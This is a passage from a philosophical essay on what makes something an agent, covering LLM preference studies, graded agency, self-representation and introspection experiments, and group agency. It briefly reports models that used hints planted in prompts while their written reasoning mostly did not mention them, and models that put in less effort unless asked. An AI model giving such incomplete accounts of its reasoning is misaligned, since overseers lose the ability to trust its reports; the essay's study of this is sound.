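One objection is that a language model's preferences may reflect the prompt rather than the model. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between earlier and later rewards. Some models reversed their choice when the two options swapped places, and some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points when the scenario changed.

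A model's preferences depend even more on the role it plays. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose between tasks, sometimes after telling them to play a character. An evil character's preferences had a slight negative correlation (−0.146) with those of the usual helpful assistant. Yet the characters shared some of the internal mechanisms behind their choices. In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that reflected how much the assistant liked a task. Pushing the activity for one task along this direction, and for the other task against it, moved the average chance of choosing the first from about 5 to 95 per cent in other characters too. The researchers found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the characters.

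Training can leave preferences that a prompt does not easily remove. *More Than Just Style* (2026) instructed models with a trained personality to adopt the opposite one. Across 138 comparisons, the trained tendency usually persisted in a weaker form. In one task, when both were given the opposing prompt, the trained model made a certain choice 66.3 per cent of the time and the original model made it 78.6 per cent of the time.

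If a model's preferences change with its role, one could treat the model in a particular role as the agent and ask whether its goals are coherent while the role lasts. People also have different priorities as parents and as judges, but they usually have some way to settle conflicts between their roles. Gilg and colleagues' results give no reason to think that a model has one.

These preferences may also not influence anything besides the choices that reveal them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that seven models ranked outcomes consistently, and the rankings predicted new choices with 94.4 per cent accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who did not know the outcome preferred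 the work done for a highly ranked one in 51.2 per cent of cases, which is no better than chance. The models could have tried harder, because explicitly asking for effort produced the better piece 76.8 per cent of the time.

The result does not prove that the models lack goals, since a conscientious translator may also do equally good work whether or not she likes the client. But Shea's condition concerns goals that produce behaviour, and a consistent ranking of imaginary outcomes is weak evidence about such goals. A better test would give an agent two goals in one long task, such as making a program both faster and easier to read, and record how often the agent undid its own changes.

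### Grading agency on five dimensions

If coherence comes in degrees, perhaps agency does too. Dung proposes replacing the single question of whether something is an agent with a profile on five dimensions. He does not assess thermostats, but his descriptions suggest the following scores for them.

| Dimension | What it measures | Ordinary thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Maintaining or seeking certain states despite disturbances; at a higher level, means-end choice | Low |
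| Autonomy | Starting its own behaviour; at a higher level, relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Low |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | Fairly high, within one room |
| Planning | Having learned to value steps for what they lead to; planning further ahead | None |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons, which may require reflecting on them | None |

On this account, one system is more of an agent than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A rat, for example, is more of an agent than a thermostat. But many pairs cannot be ranked this way. A chatbot that only writes replies has little autonomy or efficacy, because it waits for a prompt and needs a person to carry out its suggestions. The thermostat does better on both, but the chatbot may do better on planning. Dung accepts that in such cases neither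 system is more of an agent overall.

If agency is graded, we don't need to find one feature that every infant and bee has and every appliance lacks. Grading also explains why people disagree about thermostats, which have only some of the features we look for in an agent. And it makes it easier to accept a broad range of things as agents, since calling something an agent of the lowest grade implies very little about it.

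A threshold is still needed. Dung says that a system without minimal goal-directedness is not an agent. He excludes tables, which do nothing, and pocket calculators, which do not seek or maintain any state. He includes bacteria, because they reliably avoid harmful substances. A thermostat maintains a temperature, so it seems to belong with the bacteria. One could exclude it by stressing his requirement that the system aim for its goal in "many different kinds of situation", but one must then decide how much variety is enough. Anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer, for example about whether a company is an agent in its own right, must also decide which profile is sufficient.

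Coherence is not one of Dung's five dimensions, so a system could score well on all of them while pursuing goals that constantly conflict. Shea proposes adding a sixth dimension, which grades the sophistication of the mechanisms that keep a system's goals consistent. A thermostat would score at or near the bottom and people near the top. Measuring only how rarely a system works against itself would reverse that order, because people do so far more often than thermostats.

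## Representing oneself

A residents' association that discovers a conflict between its votes has to keep track of its own decisions as well as the price of roofs and lifts. Several authors go further and think that any agent, or at least any advanced agent, must represent itself. They have very different abilities in mind. A cricket has one of these abilities, and a two-year-old child may lack another:

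- Movement tracking is telling the changes that a system causes by moving from the changes that come from outside.
- A body model is information about the system's own size, shape and parts, which it can use to predict what its movements will do.
- Knowledge monitoring is keeping track of how much the system knows or remembers, and how reliable that information is.
- Reflection is representing one's reasons as reasons, which means noticing what inclines one to act and asking whether it justifies the action.

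The AI researcher Richard Ngo includes self-awareness among six traits of a goal-directed system. The others are planning, choosing plans by their outcomes, caring about effects that are large or far in the future, being unified behind one plan, and adapting the plan when circumstances change. He treats each trait as a matter of degree and offers the list as a starting point rather than a definition. By self-awareness he means understanding that one is part of the world and that one's behaviour affects it. A program that learned physics entirely from an outside point of view might lack this, because it could predict how everything in a laboratory would move without representing itself or the effects of its own outputs. Ngo thinks most animals are self-aware to some degree, which is plausible only if movement tracking or a body model is enough.

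### Telling one's own movements from outside events

When a person turns her head to the right, the image of the room sweeps to the left across her eyes, but the room does not seem to move. In 1950 Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed an explanation. The nervous system keeps a copy of each command to the muscles, predicts from it what the senses will register, and subtracts the prediction:

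outside change = sensed change − change predicted from the command

If a robot turns its camera 10 degrees to the right, the image should shift 10 degrees to the left. If the image shifts 12 degrees, the extra 2 degrees must have another cause, such as a push.

A wall thermostat does not distinguish warming it caused from other warming, because its metal strip bends in the same way whether the boiler or the afternoon sun has heated the room. An animal needs very little machinery to make this distinction. In 2006, James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig identified a nerve cell in crickets that fires in time with the cricket's own chirps and dampens its hearing while it sings.

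Human newborns also respond differently to themselves and to others. In 1997 Philippe Rochat and Susan Hespos watched infants less than a day old for rooting, in which an infant turns towards a touch on the cheek with an open mouth. The infants rooted almost three times as often when an experimenter's finger touched them as when their own hand did. They may have predicted the touch of their own hand, or they may have reacted only to feeling it in both the cheek and the hand.

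A language-model agent has a similar problem with words, because its input mixes text it wrote with text from other sources. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model would notice an answer it had not written. When he inserted the irrelevant word "bread" as Claude Opus 4.1's answer and then asked about it, the model called the answer an accident. When he repeated the trial but also added the internal activity pattern for "bread" to the model's processing at a point before the answer, the model accepted the word as intended. It had apparently compared the word with its own earlier activity, much as an animal compares what it senses with a copy of its command.

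Movement tracking is useful because a system that cannot separate its own effects from coincidences will struggle to learn what its actions do, but it does not seem essential. In a computer maze where nothing else moves, the program playing it causes every change, so it can learn to reach the exit without making that separation. The condition also would not exclude many appliances. The heating system that predicts how much an hour of heating will raise the temperature only has to compare its prediction with the thermometer reading to find out how much warmth came from elsewhere.

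### A model of one's own body

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who develops Kant's ethics, thinks that self-consciousness comes in degrees. In a simple form, it is knowing that one of the things in one's world is oneself. In *Interacting with Animals*, Korsgaard (2011) suggests that a tiger that stays downwind of her prey is locating herself in relation to it, and that an animal that makes a gesture of submission when a dominant animal arrives is locating itself in a social order.

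A robot can do more than this. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints and gave it no information about how its parts fitted together. It worked this out in cycles:

1. The robot moved its joints and recorded how its body tilted.
2. Its program generated a set of candidate models of the body that could explain the recordings.
3. The program searched for the movement about which the candidates disagreed most, and the robot carried it out.
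4. The program used the new recording to improve the candidates.

After sixteen cycles, the program used the best model to work out a way of walking, which the robot then tried. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a different gait. It had therefore learned a model of its body that it could correct and use to plan. This is a lot of self-representation for a machine with one simple task, and the machine would meet a condition that required a body model.

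Insects also seem to use information about their own size. In 2020 Sridhar Ravi and colleagues filmed bumblebees flying through gaps of different widths. The bees spent longer scanning a gap from side to side when it was narrower relative to their wingspan, and they flew through sideways when their wings would not fit.

Many researchers prefer a stricter test, in which an infant or animal must use a mirror to find a mark on its own body. In 1972 Beulah Amsterdam put rouge on the noses of 88 children aged between 3 and 24 months and placed them in front of a mirror. Infants under one tended to treat the reflection as a playmate. Of the children aged 20 to 24 months, 65 per cent recognised themselves. Later studies in Western countries usually found that children begin to recognise themselves at about 18 months.

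Korsgaard notes that apes, dolphins and elephants have passed the mirror test, but she finds it hard to say what passing proves. An animal that passes connects the image with its own body, and perhaps with whoever is having its experiences, but this does not show that it is aware of its own beliefs and desires. Failure is just as hard to interpret. When Tanya Broesch and colleagues gave a version of the test to 82 Kenyan children aged between 18 months and six years, only two passed, and many of the others stood still and stared. Nobody would conclude that the other 80 were not agents. In 2019, Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported that three of four cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, tried to scrape off a mark they could see only in a mirror. If the mirror test were the threshold for agency, some fish would count as agents but no infant under one would.

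### Monitoring one's own knowledge

Donald Davidson made a very strong form of this ability a condition for having beliefs. If I think there is a coin in my pocket and find the pocket empty, I am surprised. Davidson argued in 1982 that to be surprised, I have to realise that what I believed was false, so I need the concept of a belief. He also thought that only creatures with language have this concept. Since an agent needs beliefs, it would follow that no rat or infant is an agent.

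The weak point in Davidson's argument is his claim about surprise. A system can register that an observation does not match its prediction without representing the prediction as a belief of its own. Infants a few months old look longer when one solid object seems to pass through another, which suggests that they register such mismatches. Davidson could reply that this is not real surprise, but he would then need another reason to think that a believer must be capable of real surprise.

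Joëlle Proust claims, more modestly, that mental actions such as trying to recall a name depend on monitoring one's own mind. This seems right, since someone trying to recall a name needs some sign of whether she is getting closer. But a creature could hunt without being capable of mental actions.

Researchers check for monitoring by letting animals decline a test. In 2001 Robert Hampton showed two rhesus macaques a picture and, after a delay, tested whether they could pick it out from others. A correct answer earned a peanut and a wrong one nothing. On two-thirds of trials, the monkey could decline the test and get a less attractive food pellet. Both monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they were forced to take. They had to choose before the test pictures appeared, so they could not have been reacting to how hard the pictures looked. When Hampton left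 out the first picture, so that there was nothing to remember, they declined much more often.

The evidence for rats is weaker. In 2007 Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal had rats classify noises lasting between two and eight seconds as short or long. The rats earned six pellets for a correct answer, three for declining to answer, and none for a wrong answer. They declined most often when the length was near the middle, and they did better on difficult noises when they had chosen to answer. But a rat could do this by following the rule "left for short noises, right for long ones, decline for those in between", which refers only to the noise and not to what the rat knows.

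Infants show signs of monitoring from about their first birthday. In 2016 Louise Goupil and colleagues had 80 infants aged 20 months point to where they remembered someone hiding a toy. Half had learned that they could ask a parent for help by looking at her. These infants asked selectively and avoided some of the mistakes the others made. Goupil and Sid Kouider also found that 18-month-olds searched longer in the right box than in the wrong one, before they could see what was inside. The brains of 12-month-olds responded differently when they had just made an error. There is much less evidence for younger infants, so making even this undemanding form of monitoring a condition for agency risks excluding them.

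Engineers have used a similar form for decades. A robot that estimates its distance from a wall often stores the variance of that estimate, P, a number that is high when the estimate is uncertain. If a new measurement has variance R, the robot should move its estimate towards the measurement by the fraction

K = P ÷ (P + R)

With P = 4 and R = 1, K is 0.8, so the robot relies mostly on the new measurement. With P = 0.25, K is 0.2, so it mostly keeps its old estimate. If the robot also stops to measure again whenever P exceeds 1, it checks when it is unsure, much as an infant asks for help. A few lines of arithmetic are enough for knowledge monitoring, unless we require something like Davidson's concept of belief.

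### Devices that report their own settings

A digital thermostat may display "set to 20" and "heating on". Whether this is self-representation depends on what we require of a report. Lindsey sets four criteria for introspection, and the display meets three of them:

| Criterion | The thermostat's display |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: the report is true | Met while the device works |
| Grounding: if the state were different, the report would be too | Met, because a new setting changes the number |
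| Internality: the system does not infer the state from its own earlier outputs | Met, because the number comes from the device's memory |
| Metacognitive representation: the report comes from a representation of the state, and is not just a direct translation of it | Not met |

The display translates the setting directly, like a pointer fixed to a dial. It does better on the first three criteria than some language models do. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a model that appeared to introspect because it could report one of its own configuration settings, but it actually relied on surface cues available to anyone.

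The display is not a body model either, because it contains no information about the device's parts or what they can do. It also doesn't monitor knowledge, because nothing in the device uses it. If someone covered the screen, the heating would run exactly as before. Suppose another thermostat has two temperature sensors and no screen. When their readings differ by more than three degrees, it uses neither and runs the boiler just enough to keep the pipes from freezing. This thermostat meets the weak form of knowledge monitoring because it acts on information about how reliable its own readings are.

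One could add Lindsey's remaining criterion to exclude both devices. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, defend a similar requirement and compare it to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. The distinction is clear, but programmers have had languages with this feature for decades, and a reflective program could run on a thermostat as well as on an electrician's laptop.

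### Language models asked about their own states

Language models describe their inner states fluently, but they learned from text in which people do the same, so the descriptions alone are weak evidence. Researchers therefore change something inside a model and check whether its answers change. Lindsey, for example, recorded a model's activity on text in capitals and subtracted its activity on a control text to get a pattern for capital letters. He then added the pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it did and connected the thought with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything that could have revealed the pattern. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials with the best settings. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) puts their false-alarm rate at about zero.

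Singh and colleagues object that in this experiment, the model's state is unusual in exactly the trials where someone altered its activity. They added trials in which a prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four models often mistook these trials for injections, even after explicit instructions to distinguish the two. Models that detect an injection may also fail to identify the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models often named a common, concrete concept instead of the right one. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that an injection can make a model more inclined to answer "yes", so some apparent detections may only reflect this bias.

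Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment on conflicting beliefs. The prompt contradicted something the model had learned, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France, and the model had to classify how strongly its activity still favoured Paris. Llama 3 70B chose the right one of three possible answers 46 per cent of the time, but a simple classifier given only representations of the names "France" and "Rome" was right 50 per cent of the time. The model could therefore have done this well without access to its own state.

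Other results make detecting injections look less trivial. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection to many interacting parts of the network, and reports that disabling the model's tendency to refuse requests improved detection by about 50 per cent. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies components that influence whether a model reports an injection and where in the text it says the injection occurred. In another experiment, models given some extra training detected 95.5 per cent of injections and named 71.2 per cent of the concepts, although such training may add a special-purpose detector.

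These models can register some disturbances in their own processing, which a display does not do. It is still unclear whether they represent the disturbed states as their own. The models Lindsey studied are several generations old, so newer ones may do better. A language-model agent can meet the weak form of monitoring in a more ordinary way, by testing its code more often when the code is more likely to be wrong.

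### Representing reasons as reasons

In *The Activity of Reason*, Korsgaard (2009) contrasts human action with how she thinks other animals act. An animal perceives things as already calling for a response, so a rabbit looks like something to eat and a hawk like something to flee. She calls such a perception the ground of the action, meaning the representation that causes it. A person is also aware that the perception is inclining her to act, and this awareness creates what Korsgaard calls "reflective distance". The person has to decide whether to act on the ground, and if she endorses it, it becomes her reason.

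A dog that smells sausages on a table takes one, but a guest can notice that she is reaching for one because she is hungry, and ask whether hunger justifies eating her host's supper. Korsgaard distinguishes this ability to question one's own motives from intelligence, which concerns causes and effects in the world. A rat that works out which lever produces food is intelligent, but she would not say it has reason unless it could also question its motives.

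If every agent needed this ability, rats, bees and infants would not be agents. Korsgaard does not draw this conclusion, since her account of agency in *Self-Constitution* covers animals as well as humans, as Kohler (2021) explains in *On Christine Korsgaard, Kantianism, and animals*. Pauer-Studer comes closer to it when she says that an agent in the full sense asks whether it has a reason to act on its desires. A Kantian can reply that an infant is a rational creature who has not finished developing. This may matter for how we should treat the infant, but a nine-month-old who pulls a cloth to get a toy is already acting before she can question her motives.

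It is also unclear how well adults meet the requirement. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent chose the far-right pair and 12 per cent the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it could have had an effect. Language models have a similar fault. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which the examples in a prompt always listed the correct answer first, and models followed this pattern. In other experiments, models used hints planted in the prompt, but only a minority of their written reasoning mentioned them.

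Adults often fail the reflection condition if it requires an accurate view of what moves them. A weaker version requires only that an agent state its reasons, assess them and sometimes change course as a result. Language-model agents often do this in writing, and a much simpler system could do a little of it. A heating controller could record "heating on because sensor A reads 12", check whether sensor A is in a draught, and switch the heating off if it is. In switching it off, the controller would have judged its recorded reason for acting by a standard and rejected it. Korsgaard could reply that a reflective agent must also be able to question the standard. This would exclude the controller, but it would make the condition even harder for a child to meet.

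### A voice for the group

Groups can also represent themselves. Pettit argues that people can form a group agent only if they agree to follow a voice that settles what the group wants and believes. They may authorise one person to be that voice, or construct it through a procedure such as voting with feedback. In either case, the voice establishes the group's attitudes rather than reporting ones it already had. When a company's board announces that the company intends to close a factory, the announcement makes this true because the members will act on it.

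This affects the commitments a group can make. If I tell you that I intend to sell you my car and then keep it, I have two possible excuses. I can claim that I was mistaken about my own mind, or that I changed it. Pettit distinguishes three ways of expressing an attitude by the excuses they leave open:

| Way of speaking | "I was mistaken about my own mind" | "I changed my mind" |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting an attitude | Available | Available |
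| Avowing it | Not available | Available |
| Pledging it | Not available | Not available |

A group's voice determines what the group thinks, so the group cannot claim that its voice misread its mind. Its statements about its attitudes are therefore always avowals. It can also pledge an intention if the benefit of being trusted is large enough to keep it from changing its mind. But it cannot pledge a belief, because new evidence may require it to change that belief.

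A programmable thermostat resembles such a group in one respect, since entering 20 makes it true that the target is 20. But it has no reputation to lose, and the prospect of being trusted doesn't affect what it does.

Pettit does not make commitment a condition of agency. He says a group agent could in principle form without the capacity to commit itself, although he thinks this capacity inevitably comes with the other elements of group agency. Commitment makes the group a person, which Pettit, following Hobbes, understands as something that presents an image of itself and invites others to rely on it. In 2014 he had already distinguished personal from non-personal agents, and the bottle-righting robot is clearly non-personal. Even the voice seems to be required only of groups of people. Ants and bees play their parts automatically, so a colony can pursue its goals without a voice.

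### A higher grade of agency

Harry Frankfurt made a similar distinction in 1971. He called a creature that acts on its desires without caring which of them moves it a "wanton", giving animals and very young children as examples. He denied that wantons are persons, though not that they act. Dung's intentionality dimension also allows a system to be an agent without reflecting on its reasons. Most of these authors therefore treat the richer forms of self-representation as signs of a higher grade of agency rather than requirements for it.

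Korsgaard might object that the difference is not just one of degree. She holds that reflective distance makes it both possible and necessary for us to control what we do. Once a person is aware of what is inclining her to act, she cannot leave the matter to instinct, as a rat does. On this view, humans cannot act without reflection, although other animals can. But a goalkeeper who dives for a ball seems to act without deciding whether to endorse anything. Korsgaard would have to say that he endorses his reasons tacitly, which makes it less clear how he differs from a cat that pounces.

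It seems best to treat reflection and commitment as belonging to a higher grade of agency. This explains why we hold adults, but not infants, responsible for what they do, and it still counts infants and rats as agents. But it also means that reflection and commitment cannot exclude thermostats, which remain agents if they met the original three conditions. If self-representation is to set the threshold for agency, movement tracking is a better choice. It excludes the wall thermostat and admits newborns, but it also admits any appliance that compares its predictions with its thermometer's readings.

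The crowd of a hundred people in the hall fails every version of the condition. Each person is self-conscious, but nothing in the way they raise and lower their flags represents the crowd. The clerks with binders may read out "I'm not sure, let me check", but nothing in their system estimates how likely it is to be wrong. As the copy argument implies, a nation that faithfully copies a human brain meets even the strictest version. Like most people, it would never have seen its own brain, and it would probably believe, falsely, that it had an ordinary one inside its artificial head.

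## Restrictions on a system's parts and on the origin of its goals

If a person meets a condition on functional organisation, so does a nation in which people with radios take the place of her neurons and faithfully copy her brain's organisation. Excluding the nation requires a condition on something the copy leaves out. It leaves out the insides of the brain's parts and the brain's history, since the person spent years learning what the nation received as a list of instructions. Philosophers have proposed conditions on both, though most of the conditions on parts come from debates about minds and consciousness rather than agency.

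### Putnam's clause and Block's tiny people

In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) proposed that being in pain is a functional state of a whole organism. He describes an organism by a table that gives, for every combination of inner state and sensory input, the probability of each next state and each movement. An organism that can feel pain must have a table of a certain kind, with something like preferences and something like an ability to learn from experience. Putnam also requires that no organism that can feel pain can be divided into parts that each have a table of this kind. He added this condition to prevent a swarm of bees from counting as a single creature in pain.

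Preferences and learning resemble the goals and beliefs in the functionalist conditions, so the clause can easily be adapted to require that no agent consist of parts that are themselves agents. This seems to exclude the nation, because every citizen is an agent. The copy argument does not block this result, because the nation matches the brain only down to the level of single neurons, and the clause concerns what is inside the units at that level.

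Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, called the clause ad hoc and looked for a workable version of it:

1. The clause might bar only systems whose parts all have minds. But then it does not exclude the nation, because the artificial body and its sense organs have no minds.
2. It might bar systems with any part that has a mind. But then pregnant women and people with sentient parasites could not feel pain.
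3. It might bar systems with parts that have minds and also play a crucial role in giving the whole its organisation. This excludes the nation and spares the pregnant women.

As a counterexample to the third version, Block imagines a region of the universe with creatures much smaller than our elementary particles. They build spaceships the size of electrons and protons, and fly them so that huge masses of ships behave exactly like oxygen, carbon and other elements. You settle there without knowing this, breathe the "air" and eat plants grown from the "carbon". After a few years your body consists mainly of these creatures and their ships, but your synapses work as they always did. The third version implies that you no longer have a mind, but Block thinks you would be just as capable of thought and pain as before. You would also still go to the kitchen to make tea, so the adapted clause fails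 for agency too.

Block does not conclude that the nation has a mind. If a person came to consist of tiny people, only their microphysics would change, and no neuroscientist would notice, whereas the nation need not resemble us in its psychology or its neurophysiology. He says the important factor seems to be how the mentality of the parts contributes to the functioning of the whole.

Applied to agency, the clause would also exclude every human being if the criterion is loose enough to count a thermostat as an agent. Neurons play a crucial role in our organisation, and they would meet that criterion because they regulate their own firing rate. In 1998 Gina Turrigiano and colleagues made rat neurons fire too much, and over two days the cells weakened their incoming connections until they fired at about their normal rate again. Anyone who uses the clause must therefore already have a stricter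 criterion that neurons fail, so the clause cannot replace the other extra conditions.

### The exclusion postulate

A later restriction on parts comes from integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed to explain consciousness. The theory assigns each system a number, φ, for how much it is one thing rather than several. This number measures how much cutting the system at its weakest link changes what the system's present state implies about its past and future states. If the cut makes no difference, φ is zero.

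Overlapping systems can all have a φ above zero. The exclusion postulate, which *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) states formally, allows only one of them to be conscious. A system S qualifies only if

φ(S) > φ(S′) for every other system S′ that shares parts with S

In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch apply this to two people talking. The pair forms a system with some integrated information, but much less than either brain has, so there are two experiences and none that belongs to the pair. They illustrate this with a toy network of five small clusters. Each cluster scores 0.19 and the whole network 0.03, so only the clusters count. They say that, for the same reason, the United States as a whole has no experience.

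The rest of the theory does not seem to depend on this rule. According to *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018), versions before the third allowed conscious systems to overlap.

In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to agency. They hold that only a system that has the highest φ in the comparison exists for itself, and that it can count as an autonomous agent when it produces effects outside itself. When a person raises a hand to ask a question, the cause lies in such a system in the brain, but if a burst of activity in the spinal cord raises the hand during deep sleep, no single agent raised it. In their example, a computer with 117 logic gates reproduces everything that a network of four gates does, but φ is above zero for the network and zero for the computer as a whole. By this standard, an ordinary digital computer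 is not an agent, however well its programs pursue goals.

Functionalists will reject that verdict, because the two devices perform the same function. The theory also may not rule out the faithful copy, in which the citizens affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons they replace. If each citizen counts as one unit, the nation should have about as much integrated information as the brain it copies, and so about as much as each citizen's own brain. The theory has further rules about what can serve as a unit, which may count against the nation. If they do not, and the nation has slightly more integrated information than each citizen's brain, the theory implies that the nation is conscious and its citizens are not.

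The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a similar consequence in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015). A large enough election with enough separate questions on the ballot might integrate more information than any voter's brain. A single extra postal vote could then make all the voters unconscious, although they would behave as before. This result is even harder to accept for agency, because the voters would stop being agents even though we could see them filling in their ballots.

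### Schwitzgebel and Kammerer on the United States

Schwitzgebel argues against all such restrictions. He imagines visitors from a planet near Antares who look like woolly mammoths. They trade, marry, hold political office and appreciate Shakespeare, though they think at about a tenth of our speed. Their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons. Each insect has its own senses and nervous system, but none knows anything about Shakespeare. Schwitzgebel thinks a materialist should accept that these "antheads" are conscious, and he finds no good argument for denying it just because the insects might be conscious too.

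He then argues that the United States has whatever makes a rabbit conscious. It responds to threats, monitors itself through a census, and announces its positions to other countries. Its members exchange much information. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with 10^3 connections each, or 10^14 connections. The United States has about 3 × 10^8 people, each with about 10^8 light-sensitive cells in an eye. If one part in 300 of what stimulates those cells counts as information from other people, the total is again 10^14. He grants that people's attention filters out nearly all of this information, but says much the same is true of signals between neurons.

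François Kammerer's reply, *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious* (2015), offers a narrower restriction. Roughly, a whole does not have a conscious state if it has the organisation for that state only because some of its parts consciously represent the whole. This involves two conditions:

- A part has a role that it could not perform without conscious states that represent the whole, such as beliefs about what the whole is doing or should do.
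- If no part performed a role of that kind, the whole would no longer have the organisation that the conscious state requires.

Kammerer concludes that the United States is not conscious because it could not function unless the citizens who vote, fight or pay taxes had thoughts about it. This argument does not apply to the anthead, because its insects have no thoughts about it. Nor would it apply to you if tiny creatures took over the work of some of your neurons. You would stay conscious even if they knew about you, because a neuron could do the same job without knowing anything.

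By the same reasoning, however, the principle also admits the China brain. A citizen with a radio only has to count calls and make calls, which she can do without any idea of the whole system. Kammerer's restriction avoids the standard counterexamples to Putnam's clause, but it does not exclude the China brain, the case that made such a clause attractive.

David Chalmers suggested to Schwitzgebel in correspondence, without endorsing the idea, that a whole might need to owe its abilities largely to the relations between its parts rather than to the abilities of the parts. This would exclude a mammoth with two clever people talking in its hump. But the nation would meet the condition, because it owes almost everything to the relations between its citizens. Schwitzgebel objects that a rabbit may also owe some abilities to its parts, since its visual system may do most of the processing needed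 to spot a snake before the rest of the brain receives the result.

Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, raises a different objection to Kammerer's principle. He imagines Leo, who belongs to a conscious group and processes video from one part of an ocean trench, which lets the group see that part. On Monday Leo knows nothing about the group. On Tuesday he learns about it but works as usual. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops, but continues because the group would otherwise lose sight of the trench. On Thursday he feels better. If Leo's thought about the group was necessary for his work only on Wednesday, the principle implies that the group went blind for that day, even though the video and the group's use of it stayed the same. Kammerer could reply that the thought was never strictly necessary, because Leo managed without it on Monday. But if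 he interprets "necessary" too strictly, no part's thoughts will ever be necessary, since simple steps that require no consciousness could in principle replace any task.

### Groups whose members know what they are doing

Kammerer wanted to avoid the conclusion that a country has experiences, which most people find absurd. This is the main motive for restricting a system's parts, and it is much weaker for agency, because few people object to the idea that a country acts. We say that the United States invaded Iraq, and historians explain why it did so. List accepts that groups can be agents but doubts that they are conscious.

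The clause also has worse consequences. If no agent can consist of agents, then no company, court or state is an agent, and List and Pettit's account fails for the cases it was meant to explain. The clause would also exclude some AI systems. Suppose one language-model agent plans a software project, a second writes the code and a third tests it. A simple script that tested the code would not count against the system. Replacing every simple script with a capable agent would make the system better at its task but, under the clause, would stop it from being an agent.

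A version of Kammerer's principle for agency has even stranger results, because it would make better organised teams less likely to count as agents. Under this version, a whole is not an agent if it appears to pursue goals only because some part represents the whole and its goals. A company would not count, because its managers have to think about what the company needs, and neither would the software team, because its planner has to keep track of the project. A loose swarm of programs that follow local rules and don't represent any common purpose would count.

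Pettit sets almost the opposite condition for human groups. In his view, people can form a group agent only if they intentionally acquiesce in what the group requires of them and of one another, though acting knowingly is enough to count as intentional. A climber who knows that a mountain is dangerous puts her health at risk intentionally in this weak sense, even though she does not want to. A worker who cares only about her wages is likewise a member of the company if she foresees that following instructions will contribute to what it does. She need not take part voluntarily, so she can be a member even if her only alternative is starvation.

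Pettit does not extend this to ant colonies and beehives. He calls them "organic" agents, like ordinary organisms, because each insect plays its part more or less mechanically, as a cell does. He assumes that people never form an agent in this way, because we regard whatever we do for a group as something others can hold us responsible for.

The citizens in the nation with radios follow their lists deliberately, so they are unlike ants. They meet Pettit's requirement of acquiescence if they know that their calls move a body, but not otherwise. It seems odd that telling them this could turn the nation into an agent without changing any of the calls. But Pettit was explaining how human groups actually come to act, and in real companies people's knowledge of the group affects nearly everything they do.

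| Condition, applied to agency | Nation that copies a brain | Ant colony | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam's clause, as Block repairs it | Excluded | Excluded if each ant is an agent | Excluded |
| Exclusion postulate | Unclear | Excluded if each ant is more integrated than the colony | Excluded |
| Kammerer's principle | Admitted | Admitted | Excluded |
| Pettit's acquiescence | Admitted if the citizens know what they contribute to | Admitted as an organic agent | Admitted |

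### Dretske on learning

Restrictions on origin concern how a system came to behave as it does, rather than what its parts are. Block hints at one when he discusses the nation's screams and winces. He says the best explanation of them is that someone designed the nation to mimic us, whereas nobody designed us to mimic anything. He uses this only to weaken the evidence that the nation feels pain. The American philosopher Fred Dretske made a system's history part of what it is to act for a reason.

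Lockery and Stich introduce Dretske's problem with a man, Fred, who walks to the kitchen to get a drink. Fred's muscles contracted because electrical impulses reached them, so biology seems to explain the whole movement, and it is unclear what his belief about the drink adds. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske answered by distinguishing two kinds of cause. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press is the triggering cause of the ring. The structuring cause is whatever set up the system so that a press produces a ring, in this case an electrician's work. Dretske thought beliefs explain behaviour as structuring causes.

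He illustrated this with learning. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a bar, but only when a light is on:

1. A state C in the rat's brain occurs when the light is on. At first it has no effect on pressing.
2. The rat sometimes presses with the light on and gets food.
3. Because of this, C comes to cause pressing. It does so because C indicates the light, since a state that occurred at random would not have led to food.
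4. C now has the function of indicating the light, so it represents the light, and it can misrepresent it if something else sets it off.

What C means therefore helps to explain why the rat presses. A thermostat's metal strip also indicates something, the temperature. But in Dretske's example, as summarised in *The Nature of Consciousness*, a survey of theories of mind, the thermostat turns on a furnace partly because someone designed it to. The engineer connected the strip to the furnace because she knew what the strip indicated, so the strip's meaning was part of her reason, and the thermostat has no reason of its own.

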